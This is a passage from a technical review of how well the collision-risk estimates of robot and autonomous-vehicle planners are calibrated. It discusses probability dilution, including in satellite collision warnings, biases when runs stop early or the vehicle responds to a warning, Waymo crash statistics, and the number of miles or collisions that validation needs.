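The Brier score is barely affected by how badly the planner underestimated a rare event. A forecast of 0.09% at every step would be more than 50 times too low, but its Brier score of 0.0481 would be only 5% worse than that of the best constant forecast, 4.82%. Log loss is much more sensitive to such errors. The planner's log loss was 1.041, compared with 0.193 for the best constant forecast. Almost all of the planner's loss came from the steps with a collision, and its size implies that the planner typically gave those collisions a probability of about one in two billion. In the cautious setting, the equivalent probability is around 6%. The exact log loss depends on the smallest probability the software allows, because a single collision after a prediction of zero would make the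 loss infinite.

Neither score shows whether predictions were too high or too low, and both mix calibration with discrimination.

### Probability dilution

In the densest crowd, the robot was less careful when both uncertainties were too large than when only the pedestrian uncertainty was. Enlarging the robot's uncertainty as well lowered the average predicted risk from 1.59% to 0.76%. The robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second, and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 95.41% to 67.33%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which greater uncertainty makes a collision look less likely.

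The effect is easy to reproduce with the pedestrian whose estimated position is 2 metres away:

| Combined standard deviation | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5% |
| 1.0 m | 5.0% |
| 1.5 m | 5.8% |
| 3.0 m | 2.8% |
| 5.0 m | 1.2% |

At first, extra uncertainty raises the calculated risk because the pedestrian could be closer than estimated. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.4 metres, extra uncertainty lowers the calculated risk because less of the distribution falls inside the 0.8-metre circle around the robot. A planner with a 5% limit would reject this position when the standard deviation is 1.5 metres and accept it at 3 metres, even though the pedestrian's location is then less certain.

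Dilution may not fully explain the robot's behaviour. Enlarging the robot's position uncertainty lowered the predicted risk in all six possible comparisons, including the three where the pedestrian uncertainty was too small. In the densest crowd, the share of successful runs then fell even further, from 88% to 47%.

The published formulas suggest a simpler cause. The planner samples points only from the area covered by its candidate plans, plus 0.4 metres on each side. One step ahead, this area is barely larger than the robot's 0.8-metre square. Within the square, more uncertainty about the robot's position always lowers the probability that the robot covers a given point, and the planner ignores points outside the sampled area. Increasing the uncertainty therefore almost always lowers the predicted risk for the next step, however close a pedestrian is. By contrast, true dilution lowers the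 risk only when the uncertainty is large compared with the distance.

The way Serfling and colleagues changed the robot's uncertainty could also have affected the results. They adjusted the noise settings of the localisation program, which influence its position estimates as well as the uncertainty it reports. Success meant reaching the goal area, and a robot with worse position estimates might fail to do that for reasons unrelated to risk. Adding a fixed amount to the reported uncertainty, without changing the position estimates, would separate the effect of the uncertainty from the effect of worse position estimates.

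### Satellite collision warnings

Satellite operators encountered dilution long before roboticists. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) traces the idea to a paper Alfano published almost 20 years earlier. Before two objects in orbit pass close to each other, analysts calculate the probability that the distance between them will be smaller than their combined radius. Operators typically move a satellite if the probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. The calculation resembles the robot's, but the objects are metres across and the uncertainty in their positions is often hundreds of metres.

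For a combined radius R and a standard deviation S in each direction, the collision probability is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit:

highest possible probability = 1 − exp(−R² / 2S²).

If S is ten times R, this is 0.5%. An analyst will therefore always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss, even if they are about to collide. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) calculates the effect on warnings at a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which a NASA team used for high-risk events. An impending direct hit would trigger a warning 91% of the time if S were ten times R, 65% if it were 20 times R, and never if it were more than about 34 times R.

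Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*. They simulated 10,000 position estimates for two objects on course for a direct hit. The objects had a combined radius of 10 metres, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 100 metres. The calculated collision probability was below 1 in 10,000 in 2% of cases. An operator who expected to miss one collision in 10,000 by using this threshold would miss one in 50.

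Balch and colleagues blame the use of probability to describe ignorance about a fixed fact. A faulty thruster that pushed a satellite in a random direction really could save it from a collision, whereas worse tracking data only changes what the analyst knows. But probabilities must add up to 1, so any belief the analyst withdraws from "collision" goes to "no collision". Their theorem shows that the problem is general. If a region around the true value of an unknown quantity is small enough, a continuous probability distribution will nearly always give a very high probability to the false statement that the value lies outside it. Balch and colleagues propose moving the satellite whenever the uncertainty regions of the two objects overlap.

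Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, keep a distribution but build it to have the right error rates over repeated measurements. Their worked example has the same proportions as a pedestrian measured at 2 metres away with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The standard calculation gives a collision probability of just under 5%, and their method gives 22%. The 22% measures how compatible the data are with a collision, not how probable a collision is, so it stays high when the data are poor.

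Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, accept that a diluted probability does not show that a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park, where they are probably not next to each other but nobody has checked. They still argue that operators should move a satellite only when there is good evidence of danger, because manoeuvres carry their own risks and interrupt missions, and about 95% of the debris that could destroy a satellite is too small to track anyway. In NASA's records for twelve spacecraft, avoiding overlapping uncertainty regions would have required action in 335 diluted cases one day before closest approach, compared with 33 under the usual threshold.

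The two sides are partly concerned with different error rates. Suppose a million close approaches each have a diluted collision probability of 1 in 100,000, and ten of them end in a collision. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, but none of the ten collisions would have triggered a manoeuvre. Balch and colleagues look only at the approaches that end in a collision, while calibration covers all approaches with the same prediction. Dilution is therefore not always a calibration error, but it is one when the stated uncertainty is larger than the real errors, as it was by design in the crowd experiment.

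It is still unclear whether satellite collision probabilities are calibrated. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman note that the standard calculation starts by assuming that one object is equally likely to be at any position relative to the other at closest approach. Wide misses cover more area than narrow ones, so this assumption makes them more likely, which may not match how often each occurs. For one satellite, they combined the probabilities of its close approaches over about three years and got roughly the same total risk as a separate model of space debris. For another, the total was much higher than the model's. They also estimate that the 1-in-10,000 threshold would detect only 39% to 71% of collisions with tracked objects for three NASA missions. A rule based on compatibility with a collision could detect 99.99%, but would need about eight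 times as many manoeuvres.

The case for doing nothing is weaker for a robot among pedestrians, because a robot that loses track of the people around it can usually slow down with little downside until it has better information.

### Planners that overestimate risk

Other robot planners seem to overestimate collision risk. Trevisan and colleagues note that in tests of several earlier planners, the actual risk was well below the limit set by the chance constraint. The estimates may still have been accurate, since a planner can choose paths that are safer than the limit requires. In the crowd experiment, nearly all the observed collision frequencies were below the limit but above the predictions, so comparing them only with the limit would not have revealed that the predictions were too low.

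One common way to simplify the calculation overestimates risk. The planner replaces the circle in which a collision occurs with the whole area beyond a straight line. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) uses such a rule for a robot and pedestrians. For a 5% limit, the expected position must be at least 1.645 standard deviations from the line. If the area beyond the line contains the whole circle and the stated uncertainties are right, the estimate cannot be too low.

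This rule also prevents dilution, which Balch and colleagues explain occurs because the region that counts as a collision is bounded. The area beyond a line is unbounded, so for a pedestrian on the safe side, the calculated probability keeps rising towards 50% as the uncertainty grows. For the pedestrian 2 metres away, increasing the standard deviation from 1 metre to 5 metres raises the probability from 12% to 41%, whereas with the circle it falls from 5.0% to 1.2%. However, the rule may leave the robot unable to move. With a standard deviation of 5 metres, it would have to stay about 9 metres from the pedestrian, which is impossible in a corridor 6 metres wide. *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes a planner with a curved safety boundary that also widens with uncertainty, which makes its paths longer.

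There is little evidence from real robots on whether predicted collision probabilities are too high or too low. Trevisan and colleagues drove a robot among five pedestrians for 65 seconds. The predicted collision probability averaged 2.3%, which implies about 1.5 seconds of overlap between the robot and a pedestrian, but there was none. A single overlap could easily last that long, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that the predictions were too high.

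## When runs stop early or the vehicle acts on the warning

A risk estimate with the right inputs and formula can still fail a calibration test if the observed collisions don't measure what it predicts. This can happen when a simulator ends each run at the first crash, or when the vehicle or a human operator responds to the danger and prevents the crash. Either can make a correct estimate look too high, often by the most when the predicted rate is high.

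### Runs that end at the first collision

Suppose a car drives one-minute simulated runs, the predicted rate is correct in every run, and the simulator stops a run as soon as the car hits something. No run can then record more than one collision, and the most dangerous runs are also the shortest:

| Predicted and true rate (per minute) | Collisions per run | Average driving time | Collisions per minute driven |
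|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 54 s | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 45 s | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.70 | 35 s | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.86 | 26 s | 2.0 |

With equal numbers of runs at each rate, a least-squares line fitted to the collisions per run has an intercept of 0.18 and a slope of 0.37. The plot makes the predictions look accurate at low rates and far too high at high rates, although every prediction is right.

The last column avoids the error by counting only the time before the collision. At a rate of 2 per minute, 100 runs contain about 43 minutes of driving and 86 collisions. If the estimate changes during a run, the expected count for that run is the integral of the estimate from the start to the collision, or to the end of the minute if there is none. Brentnall and Cuzick recommend the same calculation for cancer cases. The evaluator can instead convert each predicted rate into the probability of a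 collision within the full planned minute, here 0.86, and compare it with the share of runs that had a collision.

Mixing the two methods causes a bias in the other direction. If a run at a rate of 2 ends after 15 seconds, the probability of a collision by then is only 0.39. An evaluator who adds up the probabilities calculated to the end of each run will expect about 49 collisions in 100 runs but observe 86, so a correct estimate will seem much too low. Brentnall and Cuzick illustrate the mistake with a group of babies followed for 200 years. All of them die, but adding up each one's predicted risk of death until the age at which they died gives only about half the number of babies, even with a correct mortality model. The bias is small for rare events.

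Discarding incomplete runs can also bias the result. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 collisions per minute and a software fault would cut off 200 of 1,000 runs after 30 seconds. If the evaluator keeps every run with a collision but drops the collision-free runs that the fault cut short, about 359 collisions remain in 844 runs. The correct full-minute probability of 0.39 predicts only 332 for those runs. Counting driving time avoids this problem too, because each shortened run contributes the half-minute it lasted.

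Driving time is also more informative at high rates. At true rates of 5 and 10 collisions per minute, more than 99% of runs end in a collision, so the share of runs with a collision barely distinguishes the two rates. But the average time to collision is about 12 seconds at the lower rate and 6 seconds at the higher one.

### ReSonAte's collision counts

Stopping at the first collision would produce a pattern much like ReSonAte's, whose predictions also seemed too high mainly above one collision per minute. Hartsell and colleagues don't say whether their runs continued after a crash, but their published figures are enough to work it out. For a constant rate, the Poisson log likelihood is

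total collisions × ln(rate) − number of runs × rate − sum of ln(count!).

At ReSonAte's constant rate of 0.829, this came to −740.7 for about 504 collisions in 608 one-minute runs, so

504 × ln(0.829) − 608 × 0.829 − sum of ln(count!) = −740.7

−94.5 − 504.0 − sum of ln(count!) = −740.7

and the sum of ln(count!) is about 142. Hartsell and colleagues do not report this number. It is derived here from their results.

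A run with zero or one collision adds nothing to the sum, because ln(0!) and ln(1!) are both zero. A run with two adds 0.69, and a run with three adds 1.79. If every run had ended at its first collision, the sum would be 0 and the log likelihood would be −598.6. Ordinary Poisson counts at a constant rate of 0.829 would give a sum of about 130, with two or more collisions in roughly 120 of the 608 runs. Many of ReSonAte's runs must therefore have continued after a collision, so stopping at the first collision cannot be the general explanation for its high predictions.

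The car may still have lost some driving time after each crash, for example while stuck against another vehicle. If it lost 17 seconds per collision, a true rate of 2 per minute would produce about 1.35 collisions per run, close to the 1.32 on ReSonAte's fitted line. But lost time also makes high counts rarer. Even if every run had a true rate of either 0.2 or 2.0, in the proportions that give the right average, the sum of ln(count!) would be only about 122. Lost time is therefore unlikely to explain the whole error unless the simulator sometimes counted one crash several times. Researchers could check both possibilities by rerunning the public code and logging the time of each collision.

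### Risk with and without a response

A similar problem arises when a vehicle acts on its risk estimate. Suppose an estimate of 2 collisions per minute would be correct if the car carried on as before, but the warning triggers braking that halves the rate to 1. If braking halves the rate at every level of predicted risk, the calibration slope is 0.5 on the plain scale but stays at 1 on the logarithmic scale.

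A car that brakes only when the estimate reaches 1 collision per minute produces a more misleading plot. Predictions of 0.2 and 0.6 match the observed rates, but predictions of 1.2 and 2.0 are followed by observed rates of only 0.6 and 1.0. An engineer might conclude that the estimator fails above 1 and halve its high values. A situation that used to score 1.8 would then score 0.9, the car would no longer brake, and the collision rate would rise to 1.8.

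The engineer has confused two quantities. One is the risk if the vehicle does not respond to the score. A controller needs this risk, together with the effect of braking, to decide whether to brake. The other is the risk under the current response policy, which matters for deciding whether the vehicle is safe enough to operate. A single estimate generally cannot be calibrated for both unless the response has no effect.

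"No response" needs a precise definition. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), a medical study, distinguishes risk under an "untreated" strategy from risk under a strategy of "do nothing", and estimates different hypothetical survival times for each. Similarly, if a car is already slowing down when it computes its score, taking no further action is different from never having slowed down.

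ReSonAte's risk estimate already accounts for emergency braking, so a fair test has to leave emergency braking on. It does not account for any further response to the estimate. Hartsell and colleagues mention stopping the car as a simple contingency action, but they describe no such stops in the validation runs and list acting on the estimated risk as future work. The car also still crashed often in the worst conditions, so stopping when the estimated risk was high is unlikely to explain the overestimation.

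### Forecasts that change the outcome

Economists face the same difficulty with central banks, which may raise interest rates because their staff predict high inflation. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2026), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, analyse what this does to the regression of outcomes on forecasts. In their model,

outcome = state of the economy + policy response + random error,

where the state is what would happen on average without a response. Only the forecaster observes it. The policymaker infers the state from the forecast and responds by

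strength × (target − inferred state).

A strength of 1 closes the whole gap on average, and a strength of 0.5 closes half. The forecaster tries to minimise its squared error, taking the response into account.

If the forecaster knows the strength of the feedback exactly, it predicts the outcome after the response, and the regression slope is still 1. If the strength is uncertain, a forecast far from the target causes a large response of unpredictable size, which makes the outcome harder to predict. The forecaster can then reduce the total squared error by making the forecast less sensitive to the state, though this adds some bias. The best possible forecast therefore has a slope other than 1.

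The slope can move in either direction. When the strength has a standard deviation of 0.4, Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's formula gives a slope of 1.67 if the average strength is 0.5, −1 if it is 0.9 and 0 if it is 1. The slope is 0 in the last case because the policymaker returns the outcome to the target on average whatever the forecast, so forecasts and outcomes are unrelated.

They compare this with the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts. Over successive ten-year windows, the slope was near 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, fell below zero in the mid-2000s, and was later indistinguishable from zero. They don't claim feedback is the only cause, but their model shows that such slopes do not prove the forecasters were irrational.

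The slope of 0.5 for the braking car has a simpler cause, since that estimator does not account for the car's response at all. A car's response is usually more predictable than a committee's, because the same program can brake the same way whenever it receives the same score. The estimator could therefore predict the risk after braking. Suppose braking divides the collision rate by 1 + score. If the rate without braking is 2, a score of 1 halves it to 1, which matches the score.

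For some responses, no score is correct. Suppose the collision rate is 1.5 without braking, and the car halves it by braking whenever the score is at least 1. Any score of 1 or more then leads to a rate of 0.75, while any lower score leaves the rate at 1.5, so the score never matches the rate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls such predictions self-negating and looks for prediction rules that remain valid after people respond. For a car, the easiest solution is probably to compute two numbers, using the risk without braking to trigger the brakes and the risk after braking to predict the number of collisions.

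Predictions that account for feedback can be calibrated and still be undesirable. Suppose a score of 2 makes a car brake so erratically that other vehicles hit it twice a minute, whereas a score of 0.5 would have let it continue with 0.5 collisions per minute. Either score would match the resulting collision rate, so a calibration test could not identify the worse one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that influence their outcomes, describes a related result. Perfectly calibrated predictions are often possible under feedback, but their accuracy score can still be very poor because it also depends on how variable the resulting outcomes are.

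### The same problem in medicine

Many medical risk models predict what would happen without treatment, because doctors use them to decide whom to treat. When researchers test these models on treated patients, the models seem to overestimate risk. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, using simulated patients whose true risks were known. They fitted a correctly specified model to untreated patients, then tested it on groups in which half the patients received a treatment that halved their odds of the outcome.

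The observed-to-expected ratio was 0.79 when treatment was random and 0.76 when high-risk patients were more likely to receive it. The ratio fell to 0.49 with a stronger treatment that reached three-quarters of the patients, although the model was equally good in every case.

Leaving out the treated patients brought the ratio back to about 1, but when treatment depended on risk, this exclusion also removed many of the high-risk patients. The remaining data could show that the model worked for low-risk patients but provided little evidence about high-risk patients. If a car always brakes above a risk threshold, leaving out the braked runs removes every run with a score above that threshold.

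Pajouheshnia and colleagues also tried weighting by the chance of treatment. An invented driving example shows how this works. A car receives a score of 2 per minute in 100 daytime runs and 100 night-time runs. Without intervention, the true rates are 1 by day and 3 at night, so the score is correct on average. A remote operator intervenes in 20% of the daytime runs and 80% of the night-time runs:

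| Condition | Runs without intervention | Collisions in those runs | Weight | Weighted runs | Weighted collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80 | 80 | 1.25 | 100 | 100 |
| Night | 20 | 60 | 5 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | – | 200 | 400 |

Without weights, the observed rate is 1.4, and the score looks much too high. Weighting each run by the inverse of its chance of going ahead without intervention restores the correct average of 2. The weighted rate is less precise, because three-quarters of the weighted collisions come from only 20 runs.

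Weighting becomes unreliable when some cases have almost no chance of going untreated. In one of Pajouheshnia and colleagues' simulations, 95% of patients above a risk threshold received treatment. The weighted ratio was still close to 1 on average, but its standard deviation across repetitions was 0.44, compared with 0.13 under the milder treatment rule, so a single study of a perfectly calibrated model could easily have produced a ratio of 0.5 or 1.5.

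Missing information is an even worse problem. When the data lacked a strong risk factor that also influenced treatment, the weighted ratio was 0.38, compared with 0.76 when the researchers ignored treatment. A safety driver could cause the same error by taking over whenever a pedestrian seems distracted. If the log doesn't record the pedestrian's behaviour, the runs without a takeover will be safer than they appear, and weighting will make the estimator look worse than it is.

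Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, define calibration against the outcome each patient would have had without treatment. They estimate that outcome by combining the weights with a second model that predicts outcomes from patients' characteristics. This "doubly robust" method gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct, but neither model can account for a danger missing from the data.

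### Withholding the response

The most direct way to measure risk without a response is to record the scores and not act on them. In a simulator, this takes only computing time, and researchers can compare the observed collisions with the predictions without using weights. On the road, it is acceptable only if a human or another safeguard can still prevent a crash, but when the safeguard intervenes, researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise. Recording scores while a person does all the driving is safer, but it measures the risk of that person's driving, which may differ greatly from the automated system's.

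In simulation, the evaluator can randomize whether the vehicle brakes in response to a warning. Suppose 1,000 one-minute runs each have a score of 2 collisions per minute, and the program withholds braking in 200 of them, chosen at random. If the estimate is correct, those 200 runs should have about 400 collisions, with typical chance variation of 20. If braking halves the rate, the other 800 runs should have about 800 collisions. The experiment therefore tests both the estimate and the benefit of braking. Because the evaluator sets the probability of braking, hidden information cannot affect it, and the weights are known exactly.

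A drawback of randomising is that only a fifth of the runs test the estimate without a response. The evaluator can withhold braking more often at high scores, where the answer is most in doubt. The program should make the random choice when the score first crosses the threshold and keep it for the rest of the run. If it chose again at every control cycle, almost every run would include some braking.

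### Simulating averted collisions

When a safety driver takes over, an engineer can simulate what would have happened without the takeover. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, published an early large example in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020). The paper covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators in the Phoenix area in 2019, plus 65,000 miles without them. It lists 47 contacts with other road users, 18 actual and 29 simulated.

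For each takeover, researchers restarted the driving software from the car's recorded position and speed, using the same software version and the recorded sensor data. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with movement generated by a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation showed no contact.

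There were 20 real contacts, two of which Schwall and colleagues classed as simulated because the simulation predicted a worse crash without the takeover. If the simulations were right, a perfect forecast for the car without operators would have predicted 47 contacts. Counting only the real contacts would then have given an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.43 instead of 1.

The operators also changed the mix of collisions. Of the 16 rear-end contacts, 14 were actual, usually because another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent. Of the 15 angled collisions, which typically happen at intersections, only one was actual. If an evaluator counted only actual contacts, a correct forecast would appear nearly right for rear-end collisions but 15 times too high for angled ones.

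The simulated contacts depend on assumptions about how other people would behave. Schwall and colleagues used models that always give the same response to the same situation, and describe their simulations as "informative, but not definitive". Suppose 100 takeovers each had a 30% chance of ending in a collision because some drivers react slowly. The expected number of collisions is 30, but a model that assumes a typical driver who just manages to stop would give zero. For calibration, the evaluator should simulate a realistic range of reactions to each takeover and use the share of simulations that end in contact.

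Newer simulations show errors in both directions. *AETHER* (2026) tested four driving programs in reconstructed scenes, once with other vehicles replaying their recorded movements and once with vehicles that could react. In 656 matched pairs of runs, reactive traffic lowered collisions that were not the tested car's fault by 0.28 per run (95% interval 0.20 to 0.38). Under replay, 98% of the not-at-fault vehicle collisions were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car. Most were probably artefacts of replay, because the recorded vehicles could not slow down when the car ahead behaved differently than in the recording.

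Simulated drivers can also be too good at avoiding collisions. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes an experiment that copies a simulated scene at one instant and makes the leading car brake in the copy, while the car behind reacts. A pilot with the default driver model produced no collisions, because that model keeps very large gaps. The researchers then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive and ran 4,200 copies of 700 scenarios.

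Simulators trained on recorded driving may produce too few collisions because past interventions kept collisions out of the recordings. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested programs that generate video of how a traffic scene might continue. Given dashcam footage from shortly before real crashes, existing programs often generated video without a crash. Their training data consisted almost entirely of driving in which someone had resolved the conflict in time. Adding real accident videos to the training data, with extra weight on the areas around other road users, made the generated collisions more faithful. An evaluator who used one of the older programs to simulate what would have happened without an intervention could undercount collisions and wrongly conclude that a risk estimate was too high.

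Waymo now reports far more miles with no human driver, 271.3 million through June 2026, and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault. Calculating these rates requires no simulated takeovers, but the cars still brake and steer away from danger, so the rates measure risk under the current response policy. They cannot be used to check whether a high runtime score correctly predicted what would have happened if the car had not responded.

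## Getting enough outcomes when collisions are rare

All the tests described so far need observed collisions. ReSonAte's validation had about 504 collisions in ten hours of simulated driving, but at current crash rates, a robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 390 million miles to have that many police-reportable crashes. Evaluators can use several substitutes for road collisions, but each adds an assumption, and some of these assumptions are as hard to check as the risk estimate itself.

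### From collisions to miles

For Poisson counts, the relative error of O/E is about 1 divided by the square root of the observed count. With 100 collisions the error is 10%, and an O/E of 1.0 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. For a 95% margin of m on either side,

collisions needed = (1.96 / m)².

A 10% margin of error requires about 384 collisions, and a 5% margin requires about 1,540. If the counts vary more than they would under the Poisson model, the number required rises in proportion to the variance.

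Current robotaxi crash rates let us convert these counts into miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official report of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes that met this test per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The other rates below come from data through June 2026, which Waymo released in September.

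| Outcome | Crashes per million miles | Miles for 100 crashes | Miles for 384 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 1.28 | 78 million | 300 million |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 149 million | 573 million |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 345 million | 1.3 billion |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 9 billion | 35 billion |

The last rate is very uncertain. Waymo rounds it to 0.01, but its other figures imply three crashes in 271.3 million miles. A count of three is compatible with an expected value from 0.6 to 8.8, so 100 crashes could take between 3 and 44 billion miles. Checking a predicted crash rate takes more miles when the vehicle is safer. Human drivers on the same roads would have 100 crashes of this severity in about 480 million miles.

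Counting minor contacts as well gives more events but changes the mix of crash types. Teoh and colleagues judged only 22% of 736 automated-vehicle crashes to be possibly police-reportable, so counting all of them would give more than four times as many events. However, 83% of the head-on crashes were possibly reportable, compared with 11% of the sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. A risk score that was right about sideswipes but badly wrong about head-on crashes could therefore look well calibrated against all contacts.

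### When nothing happens

Under the Poisson model, the chance of no collisions, exp(−rate × exposure), falls to 5% when rate × exposure is 3.0. After a period without collisions, the upper 95% bound on the rate is therefore

3 / exposure.

Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in three of its five cities:

| City | Miles driven | Upper 95% bound (per million miles) | Human benchmark (per million miles) |
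|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

All three appear in Waymo's tables as a 100% reduction, but Waymo's true rate in Atlanta could still be higher than the human one. A human fleet driving the same distance there would have had about a 15% chance of having no such crash.

If no collisions occur, the 95% upper bound on the ratio of observed to expected collisions (O/E) is about 3 divided by the number of collisions predicted. If the predictions add up to 1.5, the bound is 2, so the true collision rate could still be double the estimate. The lack of collisions is evidence of overestimation at the 5% level only if the predictions add up to 3 or more.

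*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) discusses the same calculation for deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a fatality. Waymo has driven slightly less than that and says it still has too few miles to test its effect on fatalities. A robot with a modest target needs far fewer miles, since showing that it fails less than once per 1,000 miles takes about 3,000 miles without a failure.

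Evidence from before the road test can shorten it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an assessor starts out 90% confident that the vehicles are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple backup system. The odds are then 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The calculation assumes the worst about the remaining 10%, which here means vehicles only just more dangerous than human drivers. Each fatality-free mile is slightly more likely with the safer vehicles, and the odds grow by a factor of

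exp(miles × difference between the two fatality rates).

For an assessor who starts out 90% confident, the factor has to reach 19/9, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, far more than the standard calculation requires. The saving in miles therefore depends on whether the initial 90% confidence was justified.

These figures also assume that the collision rate stays constant while the miles accumulate. But developers update the software during that time, and Waymo's published rates combine many versions. The problem is worse for a risk score, because an update can change the car's true collision rate, the score or both.

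### Simulated collisions

A simulator can easily produce thousands of collisions, but they only test whether the score is accurate in simulation. If a score predicts 1,000 simulated collisions and 1,000 occur, its O/E is 1.00 with a margin of only 6%. But if simulated pedestrians step into the road twice as often as real ones, and the score takes its threat frequency from the simulator, its predictions will be too high on real roads, and simulating more collisions would not reveal the error.

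Measuring the ratio of real to simulated collision rates directly would take as many road collisions as validating the score on the road. Engineers can instead compare real and simulated events that happen often. A few days of driving are enough to measure how frequently pedestrians cross in front of the car, how often the detector loses track of them and how hard the car brakes. In a bow-tie model like ReSonAte's, road data can also show how often the driving network fails and the emergency brakes prevent a collision. The last barrier's failure rate is the hardest quantity to measure on the road because each failure is a collision.

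Another check is to rebuild real crashes in the simulator. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at Nuro, an automated-driving company, with recordings from dashboard cameras and from SHRP2, a US study of volunteers whose cars carried measuring equipment. Each rebuilt scene had to end the same way as the original, and the outcome could not improve if the responding driver did nothing. Of 82 SHRP2 scenes, 81 passed. The simulator rebuilt 17% of the dashcam scenes poorly, often because it extended the jolt of the original impact into later motion. About 10% of the remaining dashcam scenes failed a check for other reasons, such as vehicle outlines that were too small. A simulator that passes can reproduce known crashes, but it may still produce crashes more or less often than they happen on real roads.

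*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the methods proposed for reducing road testing. Every method had a gap in its argument or another substantial shortcoming, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Sampling dangerous scenes more often

Even in simulation, most randomly chosen scenes may be uneventful, so some programs search for dangerous ones. Ramakrishna and colleagues built one that picks scenes at random until it finds a high-risk one, then tries similar scenes by making small changes, such as altering the rain by at most 5%. Their second program uses Bayesian optimisation, which learns from earlier results where high-risk scenes are likely to be. Of the scenes chosen, 83% were high-risk with the first program and 92% with the second, compared with 56% to 71% for three ordinary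 methods.

These percentages depend on the definition of high risk. Ramakrishna and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of risk in their calibration scenes, assuming that new scenes would come from the same distribution. If they had, about 5% of randomly sampled scenes would have been high-risk. The actual figure was 66%, so the new scenes must have been much more severe than the calibration scenes.

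A test set of mostly dangerous scenes gives a misleading average unless the evaluator reweights the runs. In the invented example below, high-risk scenes make up 1% of road driving but 90% of the 1,000 test runs. Each run's weight is its scene type's share of road driving divided by that type's share of the test runs.

| Scene type | Test runs | Predicted collisions | Observed collisions | Weight | Weighted predicted | Weighted observed |
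|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 900 | 450 | 360 | 0.011 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 1 | 2 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 451 | 362 | – | 14.9 | 23.8 |

Without weights, O/E is 0.80, so the score appears to overestimate the number of collisions. With weights, O/E is 1.60, so the score would underestimate the number of collisions on the road. But the weighted figure is hardly reliable, because most of it comes from two collisions that count 9.9 times each. Although the test provides plenty of evidence about dangerous scenes, it provides almost none about ordinary driving, where most of the collisions would happen.

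Reweighting also requires the evaluator to know how common each kind of scene is on the road, including rare combinations such as heavy rain with a blurred camera, and how likely the program was to pick each scene. Bayesian optimisation usually picks whichever scene currently looks most promising, so there may be no selection probability to use.

Comparing predicted and observed collision rates within each level of the score avoids some of this bias. If the program selects scenes only by their predicted rate, the selection doesn't bias the observed rate at that level. But Ramakrishna and colleagues' programs also respond to traffic violations, so of two scenes with the same predicted rate, they are more likely to explore around the one where the car ran a red light. If scenes with more violations also have more collisions, the sample will make the score look too low.

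### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are far more common than collisions, and extreme value theory can be used to estimate how often collisions happen from near-miss data. The method needs a measure of how close each encounter came to a collision. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), which uses field data from Volvo cars, uses the brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the hardest braking the car can manage. When this number is 1, braking alone can only just prevent the collision.

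The analyst records the peak value in each encounter, chooses a high threshold, and looks only at the amounts by which encounters exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if the threshold is high enough:

share of excesses larger than y = (1 + shape × y / scale)^(−1/shape).

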